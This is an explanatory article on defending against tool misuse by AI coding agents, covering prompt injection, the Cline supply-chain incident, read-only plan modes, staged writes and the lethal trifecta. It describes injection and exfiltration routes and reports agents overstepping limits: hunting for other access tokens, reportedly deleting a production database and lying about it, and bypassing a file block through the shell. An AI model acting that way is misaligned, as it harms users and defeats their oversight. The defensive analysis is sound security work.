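# Preventing Tool Misuse by AI Coding Agents: Read-Only Analysis, Output as Data, and Policy Decision Points

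## What can go wrong when a coding agent runs commands?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly choosing tool calls and reading their results. A tool call is a structured request to run a command, edit a file or contact a service. The model only produces text, and a program called the harness carries out each request on a real machine. This makes the agent both useful and dangerous, because an agent that can run a test suite can usually also delete the database the tests use. Developers use coding agents to fix bugs, review changes and answer bug reports, often with nobody watching the individual commands.

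Three measures in the software around the model can limit the damage. The agent can work in a read-only phase, where it can inspect things but has no means of changing them. Other code can treat the agent's output as data to store and check, and never execute it directly. A separate component, the policy decision point, can permit or refuse each action before it happens.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt, which is a list of general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the agent's working folder and shell, and finally the user's request. Each item has a role, and the roles rank in priority from system (highest) through developer and user to assistant. The harness then sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final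 answer or a tool call, such as a shell command with a working directory and a time limit. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for a single request, until the model returns a message for the user.

Each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one, so text the agent read at step three is still in the prompt at step thirty, unless the harness has compressed the history in between. A planted sentence that the agent reads once therefore has many chances to take effect.

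The commands also run with the user's permissions. When a developer starts a harness from her terminal, it can delete, push or deploy whatever she can, unless something restricts it. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Jha et al., 2026) observes that coding agents commonly inherit permissive credentials this way. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, where the operating system limits the files, network and processes a program can reach. But Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only that tool. Tools that the user adds from outside servers have no limits unless they enforce their own.

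### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from text

Engineers have had to separate commands from content in other systems too. The telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as the voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) recounts how Signaling System 7, which became standard in the 1980s, fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, where text that an attacker enters as data runs as part of a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that the database engine cannot interpret the input to such a query as an instruction, whatever the input contains.

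A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, including the user's request, the project's files and a stranger's bug report. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in something the agent will read, so that the agent follows them. Developers have tried detecting such instructions, marking which parts of the prompt are data, and training models to give real instructions priority. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not make one.

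Developers intend the roles in a prompt as a defence, but a role label is just more text in the same stream, not a separate channel. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels and delimiters as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that a model can mistake low-privilege text, such as a web page, for text from a higher role, and that the degree of this confusion predicts whether an attack succeeds. It also reports that human testers and adaptive attacks still succeed against models with near-perfect scores on injection benchmarks, at rates approaching 100%.

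The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy is a program that holds authority on someone's behalf, and a confused deputy uses that authority for whoever has tricked it. If such tricks cannot be ruled out, it is sensible to design the system on the assumption that one will succeed, and to decide beforehand how much authority the model will have.

### Four causes of harmful actions

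A coding agent can run a harmful command even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about its own coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

- An overeager action is a harmful step the agent takes to help with the task, beyond what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent met an authentication error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens it could use.
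- An honest mistake comes from misjudging how far an action reaches. The agent takes a shared resource for a test copy, say, and clears it.
- In a prompt injection, a file might contain a request to send the project's secrets to an outside address, and the agent sends them.
- A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. A hypothetical case would be an agent that switches off logging so that nobody notices what it does next.

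When Claude Opus 4.6 was a recent model, Anthropic wrote that it tested every release for this kind of misalignment but did not see it in practice. The incidents it names (deleted remote branches, an engineer's token uploaded to an internal cluster, attempted changes to a production database) all came from overeagerness. Such actions are hard to catch by looking for bad intentions, because an overeager agent's reasoning is ordinary problem-solving carried too far and reads that way.

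This outcome is usually called tool misuse and exploitation, a name that comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of common software flaws many security teams use as checklists. It is the second category in the Top 10 for agentic applications, published on 9 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by the list's co-lead (Sotiropoulos, 2026), defines it in wording still labelled "Release Candidate": "Agents misuse legitimate tools using prompt manipulation or privilege control". It lists the results as stolen data, unsafe operations, manipulated output and hijacked workflows. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) cites Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, as a real case.

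The important word in the definition is "legitimate". Sotiropoulos gives the example of a tool that accepts requests to clean up old items. A crafted input leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them, and the agent then sends the affected data out of the organisation with an email tool it is authorised to use. Each call is within policy, but the sequence does serious harm. The definition focuses on attackers, but Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* paraphrases the category to include ambiguous instructions and unsafe chaining of tools, neither of which requires an attacker.

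The cause of an incident can be hard to determine afterwards. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as a safety failure with no adversary. Sotiropoulos puts it in a different OWASP category, rogue agents, and cites Replit's chief executive as saying that the agent hid the deletion and lied about it. Anthropic concludes that the defence in all four cases is to block the action, which can be done without settling the question of motive.

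AI systems can cause harm without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues built a registry of 487 public records disclosed from 2022 to September 2026, and 92 of them involved no attack. Of those 92, 87 involved real harm to someone. Some of the 92 concern robots and other physical systems. Among generative AI systems where the agent itself acted, the registry's tables list 38 failures without an attacker, 34 of them harmful. By contrast, only 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations involved real harm.

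The authors stress that these are not failure rates. Harmless accidents rarely enter public records, while researchers publish attacks that worked only in demonstrations. Still, the registry shows a gap in testing. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark whose 1,054 cases all start from an instruction planted by an attacker. A defence could do very well on such a benchmark and still be irrelevant to what happened at Replit.

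### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an automated job to their project on GitHub, the code-hosting service, to triage issues (bug reports and requests from users). Whenever someone opened an issue, the job started Claude Code, gave it the issue and let it investigate and reply. This was dangerous because any GitHub user could trigger the job and the agent could run shell commands, as Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms. The job inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt. Cline concluded that this setup was equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access.

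The maintainers had limited the triage job's GitHub credential so that it could read the repository and write to issues but not push code. But the job shared a build cache, a store of files that speeds up later runs, with the nightly job that published new releases. An attacker who ran code in the triage job could plant files in the cache, and the release job would later restore and execute them. The release job held publishing credentials that were nominally for nightly test versions. Khan (2026) points out in *Clinejection* that these credentials could also publish production releases, because the registries tie a credential to a publisher or a package and don't distinguish between nightly and production versions.

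Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, reported it on 1 January 2026. He followed up by email and direct message through January and early February but got no substantive answer, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials, but made its most consequential mistake when it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active.

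At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline released a corrected version by 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later. The only change in the package was an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that users had not asked for. Cline compared the files and found the program itself identical to the previous release. Its editor extensions, which have far more users, were unaffected.

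Cline gave no download count. AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Clinejection*, a wiki page and a weak source, gives the figure of roughly 4,000 as a number of developer machines. The figure is plausible as a number of downloads, since one report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) puts the package at around 90,000 downloads a week, which works out to about 4,300 in eight hours.

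Cline has not confirmed that the attacker came in through the triage agent, though most retellings assume it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states outright that the unknown actor exploited the same flaw. Snyk is a security vendor and a partner of Cline. Cline confirms only that the flaw existed, that the route from issue to publishing credentials was open, and that someone used a compromised token. It describes the route itself only in terms of what an attacker "could" have done.

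Khan has some evidence for the middle of the chain. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that matches the traces of a cache-poisoning tool he had released, and on 10 February an anonymous sender claimed to hold working Cline credentials. He calls the triage job the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. He only presumes that the person behind the February package used the same flaw. The AI Incident Database qualifies its account with "reportedly", which seems right. The first link does not depend on any of this, because Khan tested it on a copy of the repository and the agent ran his planted command in every attempt.

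### Where each measure would have cut the chain

The ideas behind the three measures are about fifty years old. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and the resources they use and allows only the access that the rules authorise. It must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave two of the principles that security engineers still cite most. Least privilege means that every program runs with only the rights its job requires, and complete mediation means that the system checks every access. OWASP has added a related principle for agents, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports as "least agency", meaning that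 an agent should have only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires.

A read-only phase applies least privilege to the agent's tools. Cline's triage agent had to read an issue, look at code and write a reply, but it could also run commands and edit files. Without those extra tools, the agent could not have carried out the planted instruction, and the attack would have ended at the first tool call, before reaching the release job. The model would have been just as easy to trick, and it might still have posted a misleading reply or used its web access to send data out. Khan recommended this change, and Cline has since said that any future automation of this kind will be read-only with no shell.

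The maintainers applied least privilege to the GitHub credential, but they overlooked that shell access was also a privilege and that it included access to the shared cache.

Under the rule of output as data, the agent would have produced a small record, perhaps a label and a draft reply. Other code would have checked the record, and a separate component with write permission would have applied it (a staged write, which GitHub supports in its own agent workflows). This alone would not have protected Cline, because the damage was a side effect of a command the agent ran while working and did not depend on its answer. The rule works only if the agent has no other way to act, so it depends on the read-only phase. The rule also applies to a later step in the attack, where the release job executed files that a less trusted job could have written, without checking them. Cline fixed this by no longer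 using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials.

A policy decision point returns permit, deny or ask for each proposed action, and a policy enforcement point intercepts the action and applies that decision. Together they amount to a reference monitor for the agent. Under default deny, the system refuses any action that a policy doesn't explicitly permit. A triage policy would then have listed a handful of commands, probably not including software installation, and the chain would again have stopped at the first command. A looser policy could easily have failed, because many coding tasks require installing packages, and a package can run its own scripts during installation. Khan notes that the model can't inspect what those scripts do, and neither can a decision point that receives only the install command. The tampering with the cache would then have happened inside a running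 program, with no further tool call to check. Even complete mediation of tool calls doesn't control what a program does once it is running, so a sandbox has to restrict that.

Anderson's other conditions are also harder to meet than they sound. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the file that holds its own permissions, and Anthropic's defaults include an explicit rule against this. A language model acting as the judge is too large to analyse completely, although a short list of rules can be small enough.

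None of the three measures addresses the last step, publishing with the exposed npm token. By 17 February the triage agent had been gone for eight days, but whoever held the token could still publish from any computer. Cline dealt with that separately. It no longer keeps long-lived npm tokens, and when it revokes a credential, it now checks that the credential has stopped working. It made this change after a management page showed zero active tokens while the exposed one still worked.

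## What does a read-only analysis phase prevent?

Cline's promise to make future automation read-only could mean several things, because vendors use the term for restrictions that vary widely in strength. An agent that can only read may still be able to leak what it reads.

### Five ways to make a phase read-only

**An instruction in the prompt** to change nothing is the weakest way to keep an agent read-only, because it works only if the model obeys. Replit's agent had repeated instructions of this kind when it reportedly deleted the production database. According to *Plan Mode* from AgentScope, a framework for building agents, the plan mode in the open-source coding agent OpenCode blocks the editing tools but leaves the shell available and relies on the prompt to keep it read-only. AgentScope offers the same arrangement as an option and calls the guarantee "softer", because the model could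 still change files through the shell.

**Withholding the write tools** moves enforcement to the harness, which refuses any call to them, and planted text cannot override that refusal. But this restricts particular tools and does not protect the files themselves, so the agent can still change files with any remaining tool that can write. Continue, another coding agent, removes the editing tools and the terminal in its plan mode. Yet Continue's *What is Plan mode?* lists all MCP tools as still usable. These tools come from outside servers that connect through the Model Context Protocol, and one might look up a ticket while another closes it.

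Google's Antigravity editor had a similar gap in its restrictions on reading files. In a November 2025 demonstration that Willison describes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the file-viewing tools blocked access to a protected file, and the model then used the shell to read it.

**A list of harmless commands** lets the agent keep a shell, but the harness runs only commands judged safe, such as printing a file. The planning agent in Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, works this way and also can't use MCP tools, according to Kiro's *Planning agent*. But the same program can read or write depending on its options, so whoever writes the list has to anticipate every option that could make a command unsafe. For example, in its strictest approval setting, Codex runs known-safe reads automatically but asks for approval of Git commands whose options redirect output or override configuration,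 according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

**Read-only credentials** let a service such as GitHub or a database enforce the restriction by checking each request and refusing writes, whatever command the agent used. They don't protect local files, and they work only if the agent can't find a credential with more permissions. One agent in Anthropic's incident log went looking for other access tokens. Codex's cloud version avoids this problem by making secrets available only during setup and removing them before the agent starts.

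**A read-only file system** makes the operating system refuse every write, including writes by scripts the agent runs and programs those scripts start, so nobody has to predict what a command will do. According to OpenAI, Codex enforces its read-only setting at the operating-system level, and since version 0.81.0 its Linux sandbox can also mount individual paths read-only. A program in such a sandbox could still delete records in a remote database if it had a network connection and a credential that allowed it. A strong read-only phase therefore also needs credentials that don't allow changes to remote services.

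### Plan modes in current products

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs shell commands to explore and writes a plan, while the harness blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that when auto mode is available, a second model called the classifier reviews shell commands during planning, and by default those it approves run without a prompt. The classifier looks for actions that go beyond the request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to come from hostile text. These criteria don't cover whether a command writes anything, so a test run that creates files could presumably pass. Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user about every command outside a built-in read-only set.

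Plan mode does not block edits if the user started the session with the option to bypass permissions available, even if they never switch to it. Commands run during planning also go through without a classifier check or a prompt. Rules that explicitly deny a tool still apply.

Codex has a sandbox setting that determines what the agent can do and an approval policy that determines when it must ask. In the read-only sandbox with approvals on request, Codex can read files and answer questions, but needs permission to edit, run commands or use the network. With approvals set to "never", it can only read, and nobody can be persuaded to grant an exception. An unattended job like Cline's triage would need that combination. Codex recommends the read-only sandbox for folders without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo.

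Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, gained a plan mode in March 2026 (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). Google's *An important update* said the tool would stop serving individual accounts on 18 June 2026 and that these accounts were to move to Antigravity CLI. TechRadar's *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0* reported that business users did not have to change anything.

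Google's *Plan Mode* describes an allowlist of tools that read, search and ask the user questions. A policy engine refuses tools that are not on the list. The agent can also write Markdown files, but only in a folder for plans, and it needs confirmation to fetch a web page. The shell is not on the list, but users can add rules that allow particular commands. A rule that names no mode also applies in plan mode, so a developer who wrote a general rule allowing the test command has allowed it during planning too.

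When a person is present, this design is stricter than Claude Code's. But in an unattended run, Gemini CLI approves its own exit from plan mode and carries out the plan in "YOLO mode", without stopping for approvals. Google's example of such a run is a request to analyse telemetry and suggest improvements. If someone put that request in a nightly script expecting only suggestions, Gemini CLI could make changes without their review.

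### From a bug report to an approved fix

Suppose a customer reports that invoices show the wrong date in some time zones. A developer starts Claude Code in plan mode and pastes in the report. The agent searches for the code that formats dates, reads it, and perhaps runs a few existing tests with the classifier's approval. It then proposes to correct one conversion function, add a test for the time zone in the report, and run the full test suite. The developer can edit this plan in a text editor, send the agent back to planning, or approve the plan.

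Approving the plan switches the session to another permission mode, in which the developer can either review each edit or let auto mode take over. The plan probably influences what the model does next, and the classifier considers what the user asked for, but the agent's permissions are not limited to the files and commands in the plan. According to Anthropic's account of auto mode, edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. The agent could therefore rewrite the payment module while fixing the date, and the developer would find out from the version history. If she started the session with permissions bypassed, approving the plan removes almost all further prompts.

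An instruction planted in a bug report is still in the prompt when the agent becomes able to edit files. Claude Code has a setting that lets users clear the planning context when they approve the plan. It is worth turning on after an agent has read anything written by strangers, although the plan itself could still contain the instruction.

To make approval of the plan binding, a policy decision point would have to translate the plan into permissions, such as write access to two files and the right to run one test command, and refuse everything else.

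### Do people review plans more carefully than commands?

There is some evidence that users review plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. A plan describes the whole change in ordinary language at a natural pause, while a permission request interrupts the work for approval of one command, after a dozen others that were probably harmless.

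But the two percentages measure different things. Rejecting a plan in Claude Code means choosing to keep planning, and a developer may do that because she prefers another library or forgot to mention a requirement. Most permission requests are for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The 39% doesn't measure how many rejected plans were dangerous or how many dangerous plans developers approved.

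A better test would plant a harmful step and count how many people notice. Anthropic commissioned such a test for single commands, and participants caught only 13.6% of the harmful ones, which suggests that inattention explains part of the 3%. It reports no such test for plans. The gap between plans and single commands is a good reason to have people focus on reviewing the plan, where they evidently engage with what they read, but it is weak evidence that they would spot an attack there, particularly since a compromised agent would also write the plan.

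### How an agent that only reads can leak data

Requesting a web page sends its address to the server that hosts it, and the address can contain data. An agent that reads a secret and then fetches a page can therefore give the secret away without changing a single file. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta". As Willison (2025) defines it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an agent is open to data theft when it has all three of these:

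- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally.

Private data, untrusted content and an outward channel are all normal parts of a coding agent's work. The private data might be source code or a password in a configuration file, and the untrusted content might be a bug report. The outward channel can be anything that makes a web request, including an image that loads automatically or a link for the user to click. Willison's examples include GitHub's MCP server, which combined all three in one tool.

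Plan modes do not necessarily prevent this combination. Continue's plan mode lets the agent read any file in the project, fetch web content and use every MCP tool. Continue promises analysis "without risk" in this mode, but that is true at most of accidental edits.

It is hard to restrict a fetch tool enough to prevent data leaks. The one in Claude's chat product was meant to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that the model could not compose an address containing private data. Willison reports that Ayush Paul found in July 2026 that the tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched, which was enough to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following such links.

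Willison advises removing one of the three conditions entirely, and he considers the outward channel the easiest to give up. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound requests. It doesn't stop planted text from reaching the model or distorting its answers. Codex has no network access by default and searches a stored index of the web instead of live pages. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI, in its own use of Codex, permits expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

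### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft, but an agent can also do serious damage without sending anything out, for example by following a planted instruction to delete a repository. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to such cases. It lists three properties: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs [A], it has access to sensitive systems or private data [B], and it can change state or communicate externally [C]. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these in a session. If a task needs all three and cannot move to a new session with a fresh context, the agent must not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check.

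Meta borrowed the form from a 2019 rule in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under the rule, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*, programmers should combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

A read-only phase with no outward channel is an [AB] design. The agent can read a stranger's bug report alongside private code because it cannot act on either. When the user approves a plan, the agent gains [C], the ability to act, while the bug report is still in the prompt, so the session now has all three properties. Under Meta's rule, the agent should then continue only under supervision or start a new session. One approval followed by hours of unsupervised work seems unlikely to satisfy that rule, unless the automated checks are reliable enough to count as supervision.

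Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through a task if the order is safe. For example, it can start with internet access but no access to internal systems, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to those systems. Meta's coding example is a [BC] agent that works on internal infrastructure and filters what it reads by who wrote it. Filtering by author suits a company's private code better than an open-source project, where strangers write the bug reports.

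Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property [B] covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can write only to places that aren't sensitive, such as a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

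That answer is consistent, but it makes the rule depend on knowing which systems are sensitive. Cline's maintainers had overlooked the shared build cache, so they might well have concluded that [B] was absent.

Meta also states that the rule does not address agent mistakes or excessive privileges, which is a large omission. A [BC] agent with trusted inputs and write access to a production database complies with the rule but can still delete the database by accident, much as Replit's agent reportedly did.

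A newer objection is that models may no longer need such rules. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic suggested that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". But zero successes in 720 independent trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, at 95% confidence, and these trials were not independent because each scenario was repeated ten times. The testers had also optimised their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

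In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a project whose ordinary-looking setup instructions install a malicious package, and he still prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. The test results are impressive, but an attacker can keep adapting to a model. If an agent has no network connection, the attacker can't give it one by changing the wording of a bug report.

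### The cost of not running tests

Running a test suite executes the project's own code and often writes caches, temporary files or database records, so a strict read-only phase excludes it, and the agent loses one of its best sources of information. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, gives automated tests top place in his advice on preparing a codebase for coding agents. One of his projects has 1,500 tests, and Claude Code runs the relevant ones as it works and the whole suite at the end. He also recommends detailed error messages because they help the model work out what went wrong. His advice is based on one developer's experience, not on measurement.

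In the invoice example, an agent that cannot run anything has to infer the cause from the code. It may attribute the bug to the conversion function when the real cause is a setting on the database server. The developer then approves a plan based on a guess, and the agent discovers its mistake only after it has permission to edit. It then has to depart from the plan to fix the bug, so a strictly binding plan would be frustrating to use.

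A compromise is to let the agent write and run tests in a disposable copy of the project, with no network access or production credentials. If tests need a credential, Willison recommends one tied to a non-production account with a strict spending limit. Tests that depend on an outside service will fail in the isolated copy unless somebody builds a stand-in for that service.

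## How is an agent's output kept as data until something else acts on it?

A read-only agent still produces output, such as a label, a reply or a patch. The harm this output can do depends on the program that receives it.

### Fixed commands and typed values

Prepared statements solve a similar problem in databases. They are the usual way to write parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname. The program first sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database parses the command and fixes its structure. The program then sends the surname separately instead of pasting it into the command, and the database only compares it with the stored names. If a visitor types SQL into the surname field, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname.

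Suppose a script asks a model to label a bug report and pastes the answer into a shell command. Some characters start a new command in a shell, so an answer containing them could run anything the script's user could run. A safer program asks the model for a record with a single field, the label. It checks the value against a list of allowed labels and passes it as a parameter to a fixed request that adds a label, so the model can choose only which label to add.

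The mistake in the pasting script is an example of improper output handling, a category in OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models. The category covers any program that passes model output to another component, such as a shell, browser or database, without adequate checks.

Tight limits on what a field can express protect the program from this mistake. Without them, a record can satisfy every formatting rule and still be as dangerous as the pasted text, for example if it has a "command" field and a shell executes whatever the field contains.

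The comparison with databases also has a limit, because a model may obey text it was only meant to classify. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a Hacker News commenter who considers prompt injection unavoidable because user input is meant as an instruction. That goes too far for a triage agent, since nobody intends it to obey the bug reports it classifies. A typed field protects the program that receives the agent's answer, but the answer can still be wrong.

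### Staged writes in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub built GitHub Agentic Workflows around this principle. It runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, which starts automated jobs when something happens in a repository, such as a stranger opening an issue. Cline's triage agent ran in such a job without these protections. GitHub (2026) announced the public preview in June, and Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates the general release to 28 October.

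A maintainer describes the task in plain English in a Markdown file, whose header sets the agent's permissions, network access and allowed outputs. A compiler turns this file into an ordinary Actions configuration with several jobs. In GitHub's outline of a compiled workflow, one job checks authorisation and cleans the input, the agent's job can read the repository but not change it, a detection job has no permissions, and a final job may write comments. By default, the compiler uses a strict mode that, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, rejects any workflow that gives the agent write permissions.

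GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and abuse its legitimate channels. In an ordinary Actions job, every process on the machine can see the access tokens stored there. GitHub therefore runs the agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of files and network, and keeps the tokens outside it. The agent queries its language model through a proxy that holds the token. A gateway in another container holds the credentials for MCP servers, and a firewall allows connections only to listed domains. GitHub warns that the proxy does not protect against code already running in the agent's container, so malicious code could presumably still send model queries at the owner's expense, though it could not copy the token and use it elsewhere.

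A coding agent also needs compilers, interpreters and other programs. GitHub mounts the host machine's file system read-only inside the container, rather than installing these programs again, and covers selected paths with empty folders. The agent can run the host's tools but cannot alter them. Its home and temporary folders stay writable because many coding agents break without fuller access to the machine.

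The agent can run commands and write scratch files, but it has no credential for changing anything on GitHub. To make changes there, it has to use tools that GitHub calls safe outputs. When the agent asks to open an issue, the tool records the title and text and returns an identifier for the queued request. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs* reference documentation, this identifier confirms only that the request is in the queue. The issue doesn't exist yet, so the agent uses a temporary ID if it needs to refer to it elsewhere. The agent can also make one request depend on an earlier one, so that if the earlier one fails, the later one fails too. But completed changes aren't rolled back, so a run can end with only some of its changes made.

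Once the agent has stopped, deterministic code runs three checks on the queued requests, which work the same way whatever the bug report contains. It first filters the requested operations against limits set by the workflow's author. These limits list which kinds of change the agent may request and how many of each, for example at most three pull requests (proposals to merge a set of changes). The code then moderates the content, which includes removing unwanted web addresses. Finally, it removes secrets such as access tokens.

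The detection job then gives a second AI agent the queued requests, any patch and the original prompt, and asks it to find leaked secrets, malicious code or policy violations. This agent uses the same AI engine as the workflow and reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so a trick that fooled the first agent might also fool the second. But it has no write permissions, and if it fails to finish, no request or patch is applied.

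A separate job applies the changes only after that, with permissions that suit the operation. The job that adds labels can write to issues, while the job that creates pull requests can also write to the repository's contents.

An agent can attach a file to a new issue by giving the file's path. If the write job opened that path, a manipulated agent could get this privileged job to read a file that the agent could not read itself. In GitHub's design, the unprivileged server reads the file while the agent is still running and puts the contents into the request. The write job receives only the contents and never opens a path that the agent supplied. The server also refuses links to other files and paths to places where credentials are usually stored.

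These protections depend on configuration. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. A maintainer can write a custom job when no built-in output does what she needs, and her shell steps then receive the agent's output. If she pastes a field from that output into a command, she recreates the improper output handling in the labelling script.

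### Which outputs wait for a person?

Most outputs can take effect without anyone reviewing them. Unless the maintainer sets other limits, an agent with the relevant outputs enabled may open one issue, post one comment, create one pull request and make up to five label requests in each run. Once these pass the checks, the write jobs can carry them out. GitHub says review depends on the output's configuration and any policy gates that apply.

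ITdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management* reported that, during an early preview, pull requests from agents always needed human approval and never merged automatically. GitHub's documentation now lists an experimental output that merges a pull request after it passes policy gates. A maintainer who wants a person to read every patch should leave that output off and require a review in the repository's own rules.

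In July 2026, GitHub also began previewing a feature that holds some changes to issues for approval. According to *Agent approvals improve workflow control, not security boundaries* (2026), automations can attach a rationale and a confidence level to changes such as labels, assignees or closing an issue, and uncertain changes can wait for a person to review them. This should help when an agent accurately reports low confidence, but it is a poor defence against manipulation, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions can also report high confidence.

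When deciding what to automate, it helps to ask whether someone can undo the change. A maintainer can quickly remove a wrong label or delete a comment, but people may have already read or copied the comment. Public comments from an agent that has read private material therefore deserve review, even though they look minor.

### An agent that can only label issues

Suppose a project wants an agent to sort incoming issues into bugs, documentation problems and questions. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the maintainer could allow this and nothing else:

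```yaml
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, documentation, question]
    max: 1
    max-labels: 2
    item-schema:
      type: object
      required: [name]
      additionalProperties: false
      properties:
        name: { type: string }
```

The agent may make one request per run, with at most two labels from a list of three. By default the request applies to the issue that triggered the run. The schema at the end limits each label to a name, so the agent can't attach a free-text rationale, which could contain almost anything. The agent's only other outputs are a few built-in status messages, such as a report that a tool is missing.

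When the customer's report about invoice dates arrives, the agent reads it, looks at the code that formats dates and requests the label "bug". The server queues the request and the agent stops. The filter confirms that the operation is permitted, that the request is within the limit and that the label is on the fixed list. The content and secret checks remove nothing, because the label is a single listed word. The detection job returns a pass, and a job with permission to write to issues adds the label.

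Suppose instead that the report contains planted instructions and the model follows them completely. It can't push code or close other issues, because it has neither the tools nor the credentials. If it requests a label that marks a change as ready for release, the filter blocks it because that label is not on the list. If it requests all three permitted labels at once, it exceeds the limit and GitHub rejects the whole request.

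But if the instructions tell it to label a serious bug as a question, the request passes because the label is on the list and the number is right. Checking the request's form can't reveal that the label is wrong for that bug. The maintainers may then overlook the bug for a while, which is a real harm, though a much smaller one than Cline suffered.

A short list of labels also limits what a manipulated agent can leak. The agent can produce only seven results: no label, one of three labels, or one of three pairs. That is about 2.8 bits per run, so leaking a 128-bit key through labels alone would take at least 46 runs. The text of a new issue, however, can be 65,000 characters long, enough for the key and much of the source code.

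A label can act as a command if another program runs in response to it. Some projects start further workflows when an issue receives a particular label, often one whose name begins with a tilde. GitHub lets maintainers block such names by pattern, and a blocked pattern overrides the list of allowed labels. This is useful in a project with hundreds of labels, where a complete list would be tedious to maintain. With three labels, the maintainer only has to check that none of them triggers a workflow.

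### A leak through a permitted comment

A comment can carry far more information than a label. Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, tested a workflow that could post comments. Levi reported in *GitLost* (July 2026) that an issue in a public repository could lead an agent with organisation-wide read access to post private content in a public comment. The demonstration exposed only a README file, the introductory page of a repository, but the agent could also read the organisation's other repositories.

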